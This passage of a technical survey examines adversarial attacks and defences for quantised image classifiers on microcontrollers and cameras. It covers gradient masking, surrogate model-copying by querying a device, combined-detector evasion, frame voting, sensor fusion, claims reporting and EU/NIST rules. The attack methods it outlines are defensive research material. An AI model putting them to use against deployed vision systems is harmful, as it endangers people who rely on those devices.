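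Costa and Pinto measured this effect on their CIFAR-10 network. They found that 70% of the estimated slopes were zero in the 32-bit version and 88% in the 8-bit version. They then attacked both versions. For some attacks, they also made adversarial examples on the 32-bit version and tested them on the 8-bit one.

| Attack | 32-bit network | 8-bit network, direct attack | 8-bit network, examples from the 32-bit one |
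|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, which estimates slopes as above | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| DeepFool | 6.6% | Not possible | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | Not possible | 9.8% |

The direct ZOO attack did not lower the 8-bit network's accuracy from its clean level of 87.5%. The Square Attack keeps only changes that raise the loss, and rounding often leaves the loss unchanged. Both attacks lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy far more when Costa and Pinto prepared them on the 32-bit network, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. The direct Square Attack reduced accuracy to 16.4% on the 16-bit network, where the rounding levels are much closer together.

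DeepFool's examples transfer badly because the attack stops as soon as the label changes. The altered image lies just across the boundary between two classes, and the slight shift that rounding causes can put it back on the correct side. AutoAttack's examples remained almost as effective after the conversion.

Costa and Pinto also conclude that quantisation moves images farther from the decision boundary. The Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label, used perturbations with an average ℓ2 length of 1.38 on the 8-bit network and 0.19 on the 32-bit one. But the AutoAttack examples fooled the 8-bit network almost every time with an average length of only 0.17, so the boundary must be close to most images. The Boundary Attack's perturbations were probably longer because it searches badly on a stepped surface.

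Their explanation for the failed transfers has a similar problem. They report that the gradients of the two CIFAR-10 versions are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.00. If that were true, attacks that follow one network's gradient should hardly affect the other network, yet AutoAttack left the other network with less than 10% accuracy. The cosine more likely reflects difficulty measuring the gradient than a real difference between the networks.

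Testers should attack a 32-bit copy of the network and check the results on the integer version. Developers should also avoid making training examples by attacking the integer network directly, because the network would learn from weak attacks.

### Six defences on microcontroller networks

Costa and Pinto ran the broadest test of defences for this kind of hardware. They used three networks: ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, a detector that decides whether a person is in a 96×96 image, and a classifier that recognises four conditions of coffee plants. They first tried ten attacks on the undefended networks, then tested six defences against the most damaging attacks. The table gives results for the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change to the input that causes an error.

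| Defence | Clean accuracy | Carlini–Wagner, from the 32-bit network | AutoAttack, from the 32-bit network | Square Attack ℓ∞, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 5.6% | 9.8% | 82.3% |
| PGD adversarial training | 81.8% | 18.0% | 73.2% | 79.0% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 85.6% | 4.0% | 8.2% | 66.0% |
| Defensive distillation | 82.6% | 5.0% | 65.7% | 85.5% |
| Feature squeezing | 83.0% | 71.4% | 70.6% | 80.4% |
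| PixelDefend | 84.9% | 58.6% | 55.2% | 81.2% |

The sixth defence, Sinkhorn adversarial training, uses a different loss and did slightly better than PGD adversarial training in the assessment. Ensemble adversarial training uses examples made on other networks and gave almost no protection against the two transferred attacks.

These results do not show that filters work better than adversarial training. Costa and Pinto attacked each retrained network, but they tested feature squeezing and PixelDefend, which rebuilds the image with a generative model, on adversarial examples made for the undefended network. The attacker therefore knew nothing about the filters, and simple filters usually fail against an attacker who knows about them.

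The Carlini–Wagner column also makes PGD adversarial training look weaker than it is, because that attack uses as large a change as it needs to succeed. The average ℓ2 length of its perturbations rose from 0.26 on the undefended network to 0.66 on the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also raised the average distance to the nearest decision boundary, as estimated by DeepFool, from 0.08 to 0.42 on CIFAR-10, from 0.22 to 2.80 for the person detector and from 0.80 to 1.73 for the coffee plants.

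Defensive distillation trains a network on another network's softened probabilities. Unlike robust distillation, it uses no adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, it raised the distance to the decision boundary only from 0.08 to 0.09, so the network's 65.7% accuracy under AutoAttack is almost certainly a result of gradient masking. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced its accuracy to 5.0%.

None of these figures is comparable with robust accuracy at 8/255. Costa and Pinto made each attack just strong enough to push the undefended 32-bit network towards or below the accuracy of guessing. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack changed pixel values by an average of only about 0.8 of a brightness step. The 73.2% shows that a network of 78,000 weights can learn to resist very small changes and keep that resistance after conversion, but not what would happen if the changes were ten times as large.

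PGD adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 1 point for the coffee plants, 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.5 points for the person detector, which fell from 91.0% to 78.5%. A doorbell with that detector would make more than twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. However, some of the person-detector results look unreliable. The adversarially trained detector scored higher under AutoAttack (81.4%) than on clean images, and adding feature squeezing appeared to raise the undefended detector's clean accuracy to 96.6%. The tests may have used different sets of images.

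Feature squeezing did badly on the coffee plants, with 14.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. The size of the pixel changes is a better explanation than Costa and Pinto's suggestion that smoothing fails when an attack changes too many pixels. The attacks changed nearly every pixel in both the coffee and CIFAR-10 images, but AutoAttack altered the average pixel value more than twice as much on the coffee images.

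Costa and Pinto suggest combining adversarial training with feature squeezing on chips that have a digital signal processor. They did not test the combination, and additions to a robust network have often been useless or harmful.

### Copying a model by querying the device

An attacker who owns a device may be unable to read the network's weights but can still record its outputs. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) trained surrogate models on the outputs from 50,000 queries. The surrogates gave the same label as the target about 83% of the time on CIFAR-10 and about 80% on the person detector. The researchers then ran attacks on the surrogates with a perturbation size of 8/255 and passed 1,000 altered images to the undefended target.

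| Target | Clean accuracy | FGSM on the surrogate | PGD on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 85.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 32-bit | 84.8% | 51.1% | 40.2% |
| Person detector, 8-bit | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| Person detector, 32-bit | 86.5% | 75.5% | 74.4% |

The surrogate attack needs only the model's output labels, which took between half an hour and 3.4 hours to collect, depending on the board. Keeping the weights secret is therefore weak protection for a device that anyone can buy.

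Huckelberry and colleagues go further and claim that their surrogate attack exploits a weakness specific to quantised hardware. They compare it with Costa and Pinto's Square Attack results and conclude that it suits quantised networks in particular. The 8-bit network kept 38.0% accuracy under the surrogate attack and 82.3% under the Square Attack, whereas the 32-bit network kept 40.2% under the surrogate attack and 6.1% under the Square Attack.

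The figures suggest instead that the adversarial examples are a weakness of both versions of the network, and that rounding only makes them harder to find by direct search. The surrogate attack did almost the same damage to both versions, and the 2.2-point gap is within the margin of error for 1,000 images. Only the Square Attack's result changed much between the two. Supporting the claim would require perturbations that fool the 8-bit network but not the 32-bit one.

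The comparison also understates the older attack's strength. Costa and Pinto changed each pixel value by about 0.01, a third of what Huckelberry and colleagues allowed. When Costa and Pinto prepared the Square Attack on the 32-bit network, it cut the 8-bit network's accuracy to 29.9%, lower than the surrogate attack did with larger changes.

Huckelberry and colleagues attribute the smaller effect on the person detector to the single, simple boundary between its two classes. The surrogate's poor quality is a more convincing explanation. Its accuracy was only about 70% to 72%, compared with 85.6% for the target, and two networks guessing at random between two labels would agree half the time. When Costa and Pinto used a 32-bit version of their own person detector instead of a surrogate, AutoAttack reduced the 8-bit version's accuracy to 2.2%, so a two-class detector is not necessarily hard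 to fool.

### Fewer bits and poor images

Quantisation can also make a network worse at handling bad weather and noise, even without an attacker. *Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) tested networks on ImageNet photographs with various kinds of corruption, storing the weights in 4 bits, half the usual number. The table gives results for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The last column averages the results for low contrast and three kinds of noise, all at the highest severity.

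| Bits per weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 79.9% | 34.0% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.2% |

Quantising to 4 bits lowered clean accuracy by less than 1 point and accuracy on corrupted images by 4.5 points. Low contrast caused the largest drop, from 39.5% to 33.8%. The 4.5-point figure covers only the corruptions on which quantisation did the most harm, so the average over all kinds would be smaller. The experiment did not cover 8-bit networks, which are much closer to the original. The results still show that testing only clean accuracy can miss a real loss, so a developer should repeat the tests on fog, noise and low contrast after conversion.

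The results for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, are less informative. It lost only 0.15 points under one type of noise, but its file shrank only from 97.8 MB to 91.0 MB, so most of its weights apparently stayed in their original form.

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues also propose a repair that adds a small correction to the quantised network's last layer and trains only that correction, using clean images. For DeiT-S it recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost to low contrast, but less than half a point of the roughly 4 points lost to each kind of noise. On ResNet-50 it raised accuracy under noise to 27.0%, compared with 19.8% for the 32-bit network. Quantisation had caused almost no loss there, so the gain must have come mainly from the extra training. A fair comparison would give the 32-bit network the same correction.

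The correction is small enough to send over a slow connection, which suits devices that are hard to update. The smallest version that Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues tried, about 6 KB, recovered 0.8 of the 4 points lost to quantisation on sketches. However, they tested the correction only on natural changes, not on attacks.

### How many predictions fit in a frame

At 30 frames a second, three predictions of 10 milliseconds each fit in a frame, with about 3 milliseconds left for everything else. The table applies this timing to the defences that need repeated predictions, assuming the device makes them one after another. The last column gives the distance a car travels at 30 mph before the device produces an answer.

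| Defence | Predictions | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 10 ms | 0.1 m |
| Feature squeezing as an alarm, two filters | 3 | 30 ms plus the filters | 0.4 m |
| PatchCleanser, 4 masks | 4 | 40 ms | 0.5 m |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks that all agree | 36 | 360 ms | 5 m |
| Randomised smoothing, 100 noisy copies | 100 | 1 s | 13 m |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks, worst case | 1,296 | 13 s | 174 m |

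A traffic-sign camera does not need a new decision for every frame. At 30 mph, the last 30 metres before a sign leave time for six PatchCleanser decisions with 36 masks, or two decisions with a small smoothing vote. The main obstacle is PatchCleanser's worst case, which an attacker can try to trigger deliberately and which takes so long that the car would pass the sign well before the decision arrived. Smoothing with a vote of 100 copies also gives only a small certified radius.

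Ten milliseconds is optimistic for many devices. On a Jetson Nano, a frame has room for two predictions with MobileNetV2 and only one with ResNet-50. Microcontrollers are slower still. Dividing the total query times that Huckelberry and colleagues report by the number of queries gives these averages for very small networks:

| Board | CIFAR-10 classifier | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| NUCLEO-F401RE | 245 ms | 158 ms |
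| NUCLEO-G474RE | 130 ms | 86 ms |
| NUCLEO-H743ZI2 | 36 ms | 36 ms |

The fastest board may be quicker than the tests showed, since the camera delivered at most 30 frames a second. The slowest would take almost 9 seconds to classify one CIFAR-10 image under 36 masks, and nearly 25 seconds to classify 100 noisy copies. On boards this slow, repeated predictions make sense only for tasks that can wait, such as checking a plant for disease.

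A dedicated accelerator can make it feasible to run many predictions per frame. Costa and Pinto mention one that makes 3,200 predictions a second on 12.2 milliwatts. At 30 frames a second, that is about 107 predictions per frame, enough for 36 masks or 100 noisy copies if the network is small enough for the chip. Each prediction takes about 3.8 microjoules, so one per frame needs 0.11 milliwatts, 36 need 4.1 and 100 need 11.4. A device limited to 1 milliwatt could run eight per frame. The network would also have to recognise objects behind a mask or under heavy noise, which is harder for a small network.

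Some training methods make a certificate possible without repeated predictions. They calculate the range of outputs that any allowed change to the input could produce and push that whole range towards the correct label. One such network on RobustBench labels an image with a single prediction and has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, too low for almost any product.

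### What filters and purifiers add

Costa and Pinto estimate, without measuring it, that the extra load of feature squeezing is "probably insignificant" on chips with a signal processor. By a rough count of operations, rounding a 96×96 colour image takes about 7,000 steps, because a 32-bit chip can clear the last bits of four values at once. At 84 MHz, that takes less than half a millisecond.

A 3×3 median filter takes much longer. Finding the median of nine values takes about 19 comparisons, or 525,000 for the whole image. At four clock cycles per comparison, the same chip needs about 25 milliseconds. That is a sixth of the time the slowest board takes to run person detection once, but most of the frame time on a faster device with no signal processor to speed up the filter. The filter needs less than 1 KB of extra memory because it works on three rows at a time. Developers should time both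 filters on the actual board, because copying the image in and out of memory can take longer than the arithmetic.

Purifiers are much harder to fit on small hardware. The generative network in the PixelDefend test has more than 2 million weights, which take up over 2 MB in 8-bit form, and Costa and Pinto judged it too large for microcontrollers. It also computes pixel values one at a time, up to 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, which would take about 31 seconds at 10 milliseconds each.

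Diffusion purifiers run their denoising network once per step. If each step took as long as a prediction, 10 milliseconds, three steps and the final prediction would take 40 milliseconds, which is longer than a frame, and 100 steps would take a second. Steps would usually take longer than this, because the denoiser tends to be much larger than an embedded classifier. The device would also have to hold both networks in memory.

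## Choosing defences and stating what they achieve

Most purifiers and many patch defences are too slow or need too much memory for a small device. For each attack in the threat model, the developer then has to choose a remaining defence that works against it, and check that the defence prevents more harm than it causes on ordinary images.

### From threat and hardware to a defence

Adding a defence is worthwhile if

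a · k · G > (1 − a) · C

Here a is the share of inputs that are attacked, and k is how many times more harmful an error under attack is than an ordinary one. G is the gain in robust accuracy and C is the loss in clean accuracy.

When Tsipras and colleagues adversarially trained a network at 8/255, it gained 41.9 points of robust accuracy and lost 12.6 points of clean accuracy. If attackers alter one frame in a thousand, an error under attack has to be about 300 times as harmful as an ordinary error to justify that loss. Training at 2/255 gained 68.93 points of robust accuracy against attacks of that size and lost only 2.56 points of clean accuracy, so an error under attack has to be only about 37 times as harmful. The harm from missing a stop sign at a junction the attacker chose might be great enough to justify either loss, but the harm from misreading a coffee leaf would not.

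G is close to zero if the attacker uses a method that the defence does not cover. The developer should therefore go through the table separately for each attack in the threat model.

| Attack and hardware | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Covering or removing the object does the same harm, or errors matter little | No added defence | The system needs a safe response to missing objects anyway |
| The attacker can write to the sensor bus | Authenticate the link from camera to processor | The attacker can send a clean picture of another scene |
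| Small changes across the whole image | Adversarial training, at the smallest budget that covers the threat | It has the best record under adaptive attack and adds no running time |
| A sticker, with time for only one prediction | Adversarial training with rectangles | It also adds no running time |
| One patch of limited size, with time for at least 36 predictions | PatchCleanser, with a limit on second-round predictions | It gives a certificate and costs little clean accuracy |
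| A picture hidden in the full-size frame | Resizing that averages all pixels | It removes the weakness cheaply |
| Ordinary sensor noise | A cheap filter, if clean accuracy holds | It may help image quality, but does not count as protection against an informed attacker |
| Pulsed light or patterns that disturb depth | A check inside the camera's processing, or a second sensor | The error is not a small change that a filter can remove |

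If the device stops PatchCleanser at a time limit, the certificate covers only the predictions PatchCleanser finishes. If adversarial training fails on a very small network even at a lower budget, the developer should leave out adversarial training, because the network would lose clean accuracy and gain no robustness.

Crude attacks belong in the test plan too. AI 100-2, the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025), describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring instead of computing gradients. The study shows that real attackers use simple methods when those are enough. It does not rule out optimised attacks, because the sample would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently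 wrong.

Evtimov and colleagues prefer to leave the classifier unchanged and put separate checks in front of it, because engineers can replace a check quickly when a new attack appears. This advantage is smaller on a device that rarely receives updates. Evtimov and colleagues also expect checks that use neural networks to have their own adversarial examples, and note a shortage of training data. Standard image collections, for instance, do not label printed or projected objects separately from real ones.

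For the traffic-sign camera, these choices lead to adversarial training with rectangles and a small ℓ∞ budget, and to resizing that averages pixels. PatchCleanser is a poor fit because the threat model allows several stickers and an attacker can make it run at its slowest.

### Joining weak defences

Developers often hope that several weak defences will cover one another's gaps. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this idea on three combinations:

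- Feature squeezing combines rounding and smoothing to detect attacks.
- A group of specialists adds networks trained on subsets of the classes to one general network, and treats disagreement as a sign of attack.
- A set of three detectors, which different teams had designed separately, rejects an image if any one of them raises an alarm.

The attacker knew each defence completely and looked for the smallest successful change. For the specialists, the attack minimised

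‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ J(Fⱼ(x′), y*)

where J is a penalty that falls as network Fⱼ moves towards the wrong label y*, and c sets its weight. Each additional network that can output y* adds one term to the sum.

To attack the detectors, He and colleagues treated an alarm as an extra class called "adversarial". Its score was the classifier's largest logit multiplied by D + 1, where D is the highest detector output and a positive value means an alarm. If the largest logit is 10 and D is 0.2, "adversarial" scores 12 and becomes the predicted class. Lowering D to −0.2 reduces that score to 8, so the class with the logit of 10 is predicted instead. An ordinary attack on this enlarged classifier can therefore avoid all three detectors at once.

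The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the successful perturbations.

| Combination | Images | No defence | Rounding alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | Not used | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | Not used | 0.18 |

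The attacks on feature squeezing and the specialists succeeded on every image tested, in samples of up to 100 images per dataset. He and colleagues describe all the changes as small. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where a change of length 0.601 spread evenly over the image is less than 3 brightness steps per value. On digits, a change of length 4.76 spread the same way is about 43 steps per pixel, which is easy to see, so feature squeezing did make that attack more conspicuous.

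The CIFAR-10 row for feature squeezing also suggests that the attack on rounding was weak. Fooling the combined defence should be at least about as hard as fooling rounding alone, yet it took a smaller change. The attack on rounding probably missed smaller perturbations that would have worked.

Warren He and colleagues think combining defences adds little because one adversarial example often fools several of them. Examples made to evade one detector also evaded another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair. The weakest detector missed at least 92% of the examples made to evade either of the others, so it added almost nothing to the combination.

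*ATHENA* (2020) proposes using many more weak defences. Each consists of an image transformation and a classifier trained on images transformed in that way, and the classifiers' outputs can be combined by majority vote. It argues that a large, varied set of transformations might handle every kind of attack, which two or three cannot. But an attacker facing 20 classifiers can add 20 terms to the loss as easily as three, and can do the extra computation on a separate computer. The device has to run all 20 classifiers, which takes 200 milliseconds at 10 milliseconds each. Even copies as small as ResNet-8 would need about 1.6 MB of flash in total.

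Putting a filter in front of an adversarially trained network also has a poor record. Thermometer encoding and the learned compressor CRDR, for example, both did more harm than good. A developer should keep the filter only if the complete system performs better under an adaptive attack than the robust network alone.

Combining defences makes more sense when each covers a different attack, such as PatchCleanser for patches and adversarial training for small changes. The developer still has to measure the combination, because PatchCleanser needs a classifier that is accurate on partly covered images, and adversarial training may reduce that accuracy.

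### Checks across frames

A camera sees an object many times, so the software can combine its readings. Suppose an attack makes the network misread a share p of frames. A majority vote over five frames is wrong when at least three readings are wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The record CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 26.3% of attacked images. With p = 0.263, the three terms are 0.099, 0.018 and 0.001, so the vote is wrong 11.8% of the time.

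But a sticker appears in every frame. If each sticker fools the model in either all five frames or none, the vote is still wrong 26.3% of the time. The real error rate will usually fall between these two cases. If half the approaches follow each pattern, it is about 19%.

Voting across frames helps the attacker when the attack succeeds in most frames. The stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues worked in 84.8% of the frames from a moving car. If errors were independent between frames, the attack would win a five-frame majority vote 97% of the time.

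In video experiments, Evtimov and colleagues found that a physical attack often came close to its goal in some frames and failed in others. The developer can use this variation by choosing frames that are far apart. At 30 mph and 30 frames a second, five consecutive frames cover less than 2 metres of road and look nearly the same, whereas five frames spread over the last 30 metres show the sign at quite different sizes and angles.

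The best voting rule also depends on the harm. The calculations below again assume five independent readings, each with a 26.3% error rate, and an attacker who wants the same wrong result each time.

| Rule | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| Show the sign after one reading | 0.1% | 78% |
| Show the sign after three of five readings | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Show the sign only if all five agree | 78% | 0.1% |

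The traffic-sign camera could therefore show a stop sign after one reading, since the main danger is missing it. It could show a speed limit only after three readings, since the main danger there is a false sign. Showing stop signs after a single reading will produce more false ones, and the developer has to check that drivers do not start ignoring the display.

Evtimov and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between frames as a possible sign of attack, but ordinary mistakes also cause disagreement. If the camera misreads 5% of normal frames independently, about 23% of normal five-frame groups contain at least one error. The alarm should therefore require more than one odd reading, and it will still miss a sticker that causes the same error in every frame.

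### When a second sensor helps

Evtimov and colleagues expect a second kind of input to make attacks harder. NIST is less optimistic, reporting that an attack on one input can defeat a model that takes several kinds, even when the others are untouched, and that training on clean data does not seem to help. Researchers have also found efficient ways to attack several inputs together. Adversarial training may require too much computation as the number of input combinations grows.

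A single network trained on camera and radar data may learn to rely mostly on the camera. Two separate systems, with a simple rule to compare their answers, at least make a conflict visible. The second system also has to measure something that the attack does not change. Radar can check the distance to a vehicle whose stripes confuse a stereo camera, but it cannot read a speed limit. Lidar would only confirm that a false sign is a real, flat board. A map of known limits is a better check for speed limits, although it will be wrong at new roadworks.

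The rule for resolving disagreements between sensors determines whether it is easier for an attacker to hide an obstacle or create a false one. Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time on the camera and 10% of the time on the radar, independently. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker who attacks both can hide an obstacle 5% of the time and create a false one 55% of the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, the attacker can hide one 55% of the time and create a false one 5% of the time. In the deployed systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, the code that combined several models' outputs was often the source of the vulnerability, so it needs its own attack tests.

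A second sensor is easiest to justify when a wrong reading triggers an action such as braking. In a doorbell, the sensor's price and power use will usually outweigh the benefit.

### A sound claim and a misleading one

The table uses invented figures for the traffic-sign camera. Both columns could describe the same product, and every entry in the middle column could be literally true.

| | Misleading claim | Sound claim |
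|---|---|---|
| Headline | "99% robust to adversarial attacks" | "52% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255; stickers hid the stop sign in 4 of 30 passes" |
| Budget | Not stated | ℓ∞ 8/255 for digital attacks; stickers covering up to 20% of the sign's face |
| Attack | One-step FGSM | AutoAttack and an adaptive attack on a 32-bit copy, with the results rechecked on the 8-bit network; stickers made with full knowledge of the weights |
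| Tested build | A 32-bit network on a workstation | The 8-bit network from firmware 2.3 for digital attacks; the complete camera for road passes |
| Clean accuracy | Not stated | 91%, compared with 95% without adversarial training |
| Robust accuracy | 99% of images the network first classified correctly | 52% of all 2,000 test images; 61% for stop signs and 44% for the worst speed limit |
| False signs | Not tested | Posters produced a false speed limit in 7 of 30 passes |
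| Tester | The developers | An outside team with the weights and source code |
| Untested attacks | None listed | Pulsed light, several posters at once, and any attack in fog |

Counting only the images the network first classified correctly would raise the sound figure from 52% to 57%. Most of the remaining difference comes from the weak attack.

The road results also need a margin of error. Four successes in 30 passes are consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 31%, and seven successes with a rate between about 10% and 42%. A buyer who needs a narrower range has to ask for more passes.

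A claim about a defence should list the attacks that were not tested, so that readers do not assume the defence protects against them. The claim also needs checks for masked gradients and weak attacks, because stating the attack and its exact budget does not prove that the test worked.

### What to monitor and when to test again

A device in use has no correct labels to compare with its answers, so the maker cannot measure robust accuracy directly. It can record signs of trouble:

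- disagreements between frames, or between the camera and the map
- sudden changes in brightness between exposures
- unusual numbers of rejected inputs or slow decisions
- reports from drivers of missed or false signs.

A random mistake usually affects one car once, while a sticker may fool every car of the same model at the same junction. The maker can therefore use data from its fleet to look for places where disagreements cluster, then send someone to inspect the sign. This requires a data connection and location records, which create a privacy risk. It misses an attack that fools every frame and agrees with the map.

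The maker should repeat the tests after any change to the weights, number format, lens, image processing, resizing or voting rule, because each can change the complete system's output. A new use also requires new tests, because a camera that was safe enough to inform a driver may not be safe enough to control the brakes. The maker should also test again when new attacks on similar defences appear, even if the product has not changed.

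Evtimov and colleagues found that updating a model can be slow because other software depends on the pattern of its outputs. In some systems, engineers had to keep the old model running beside the new one until they had collected enough data. They propose a public database of failures, like the one for ordinary software vulnerabilities, so that one maker's discovery can prompt others to test. Independent reviewers should also help test a system, since its designers tend to miss their own mistakes.

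### What official texts ask for

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives those for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:

- Makers must declare accuracy levels and the measures used in the instructions for use.
- Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this.
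- Systems must resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples.

The article does not specify an attack, perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. On a literal reading, a maker could meet the duty to declare accuracy by reporting only clean accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and offers its analysis as a guide for the technical standards meant to support the provisions.

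Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU gave for amending the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as those in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices.

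Most of these rules do not apply directly to cars. Vehicles come under Section B of the Act's Annex I, and according to the 2026 regulation, separate laws govern Section B products for most purposes. Those laws will eventually include requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15. The Act amends two vehicle laws, Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144, which are listed in its full title (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). The maker of a traffic-sign camera should watch those laws rather than treat August 2028 as its deadline.

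For other products, much depends on the maker's declared purpose. Under the 2026 regulation, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only assists the user or adds convenience. A detector that stops a machine when a hand comes near would qualify, while one that announces visitors probably would not.

A product can also be presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and its declaration of conformity covers those requirements. A buyer should still ask for the attack results, because such a declaration does not include a figure for robust accuracy.

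NIST's non-binding taxonomy lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification (mathematical proof of a network's behaviour) as the three classes of defence that have proved resilient. It describes all three as trading accuracy for robustness and requiring extra computation. NIST also wants developers to measure clean and robust accuracy together. Developers can easily reject an option that is worse on both, but the choice between the rest depends on what the product is for.

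NIST warns that quantised models inherit the original's weaknesses and that rounding errors can add more, so organisations should monitor them continuously. Costa and Pinto found no such added weaknesses when they converted their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 8 bits, but they tested only very small perturbations. NIST also concludes that testing cannot rule out every attack and that organisations may need other safeguards where the stakes are high. For example, a car could slow down when its sensors disagree.

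ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed but perform inadequately. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering and is the most relevant to deliberate attacks. These standards can help a maker organise its safety case, but the maker still has to choose the attacks, budgets and pass marks for its own camera.
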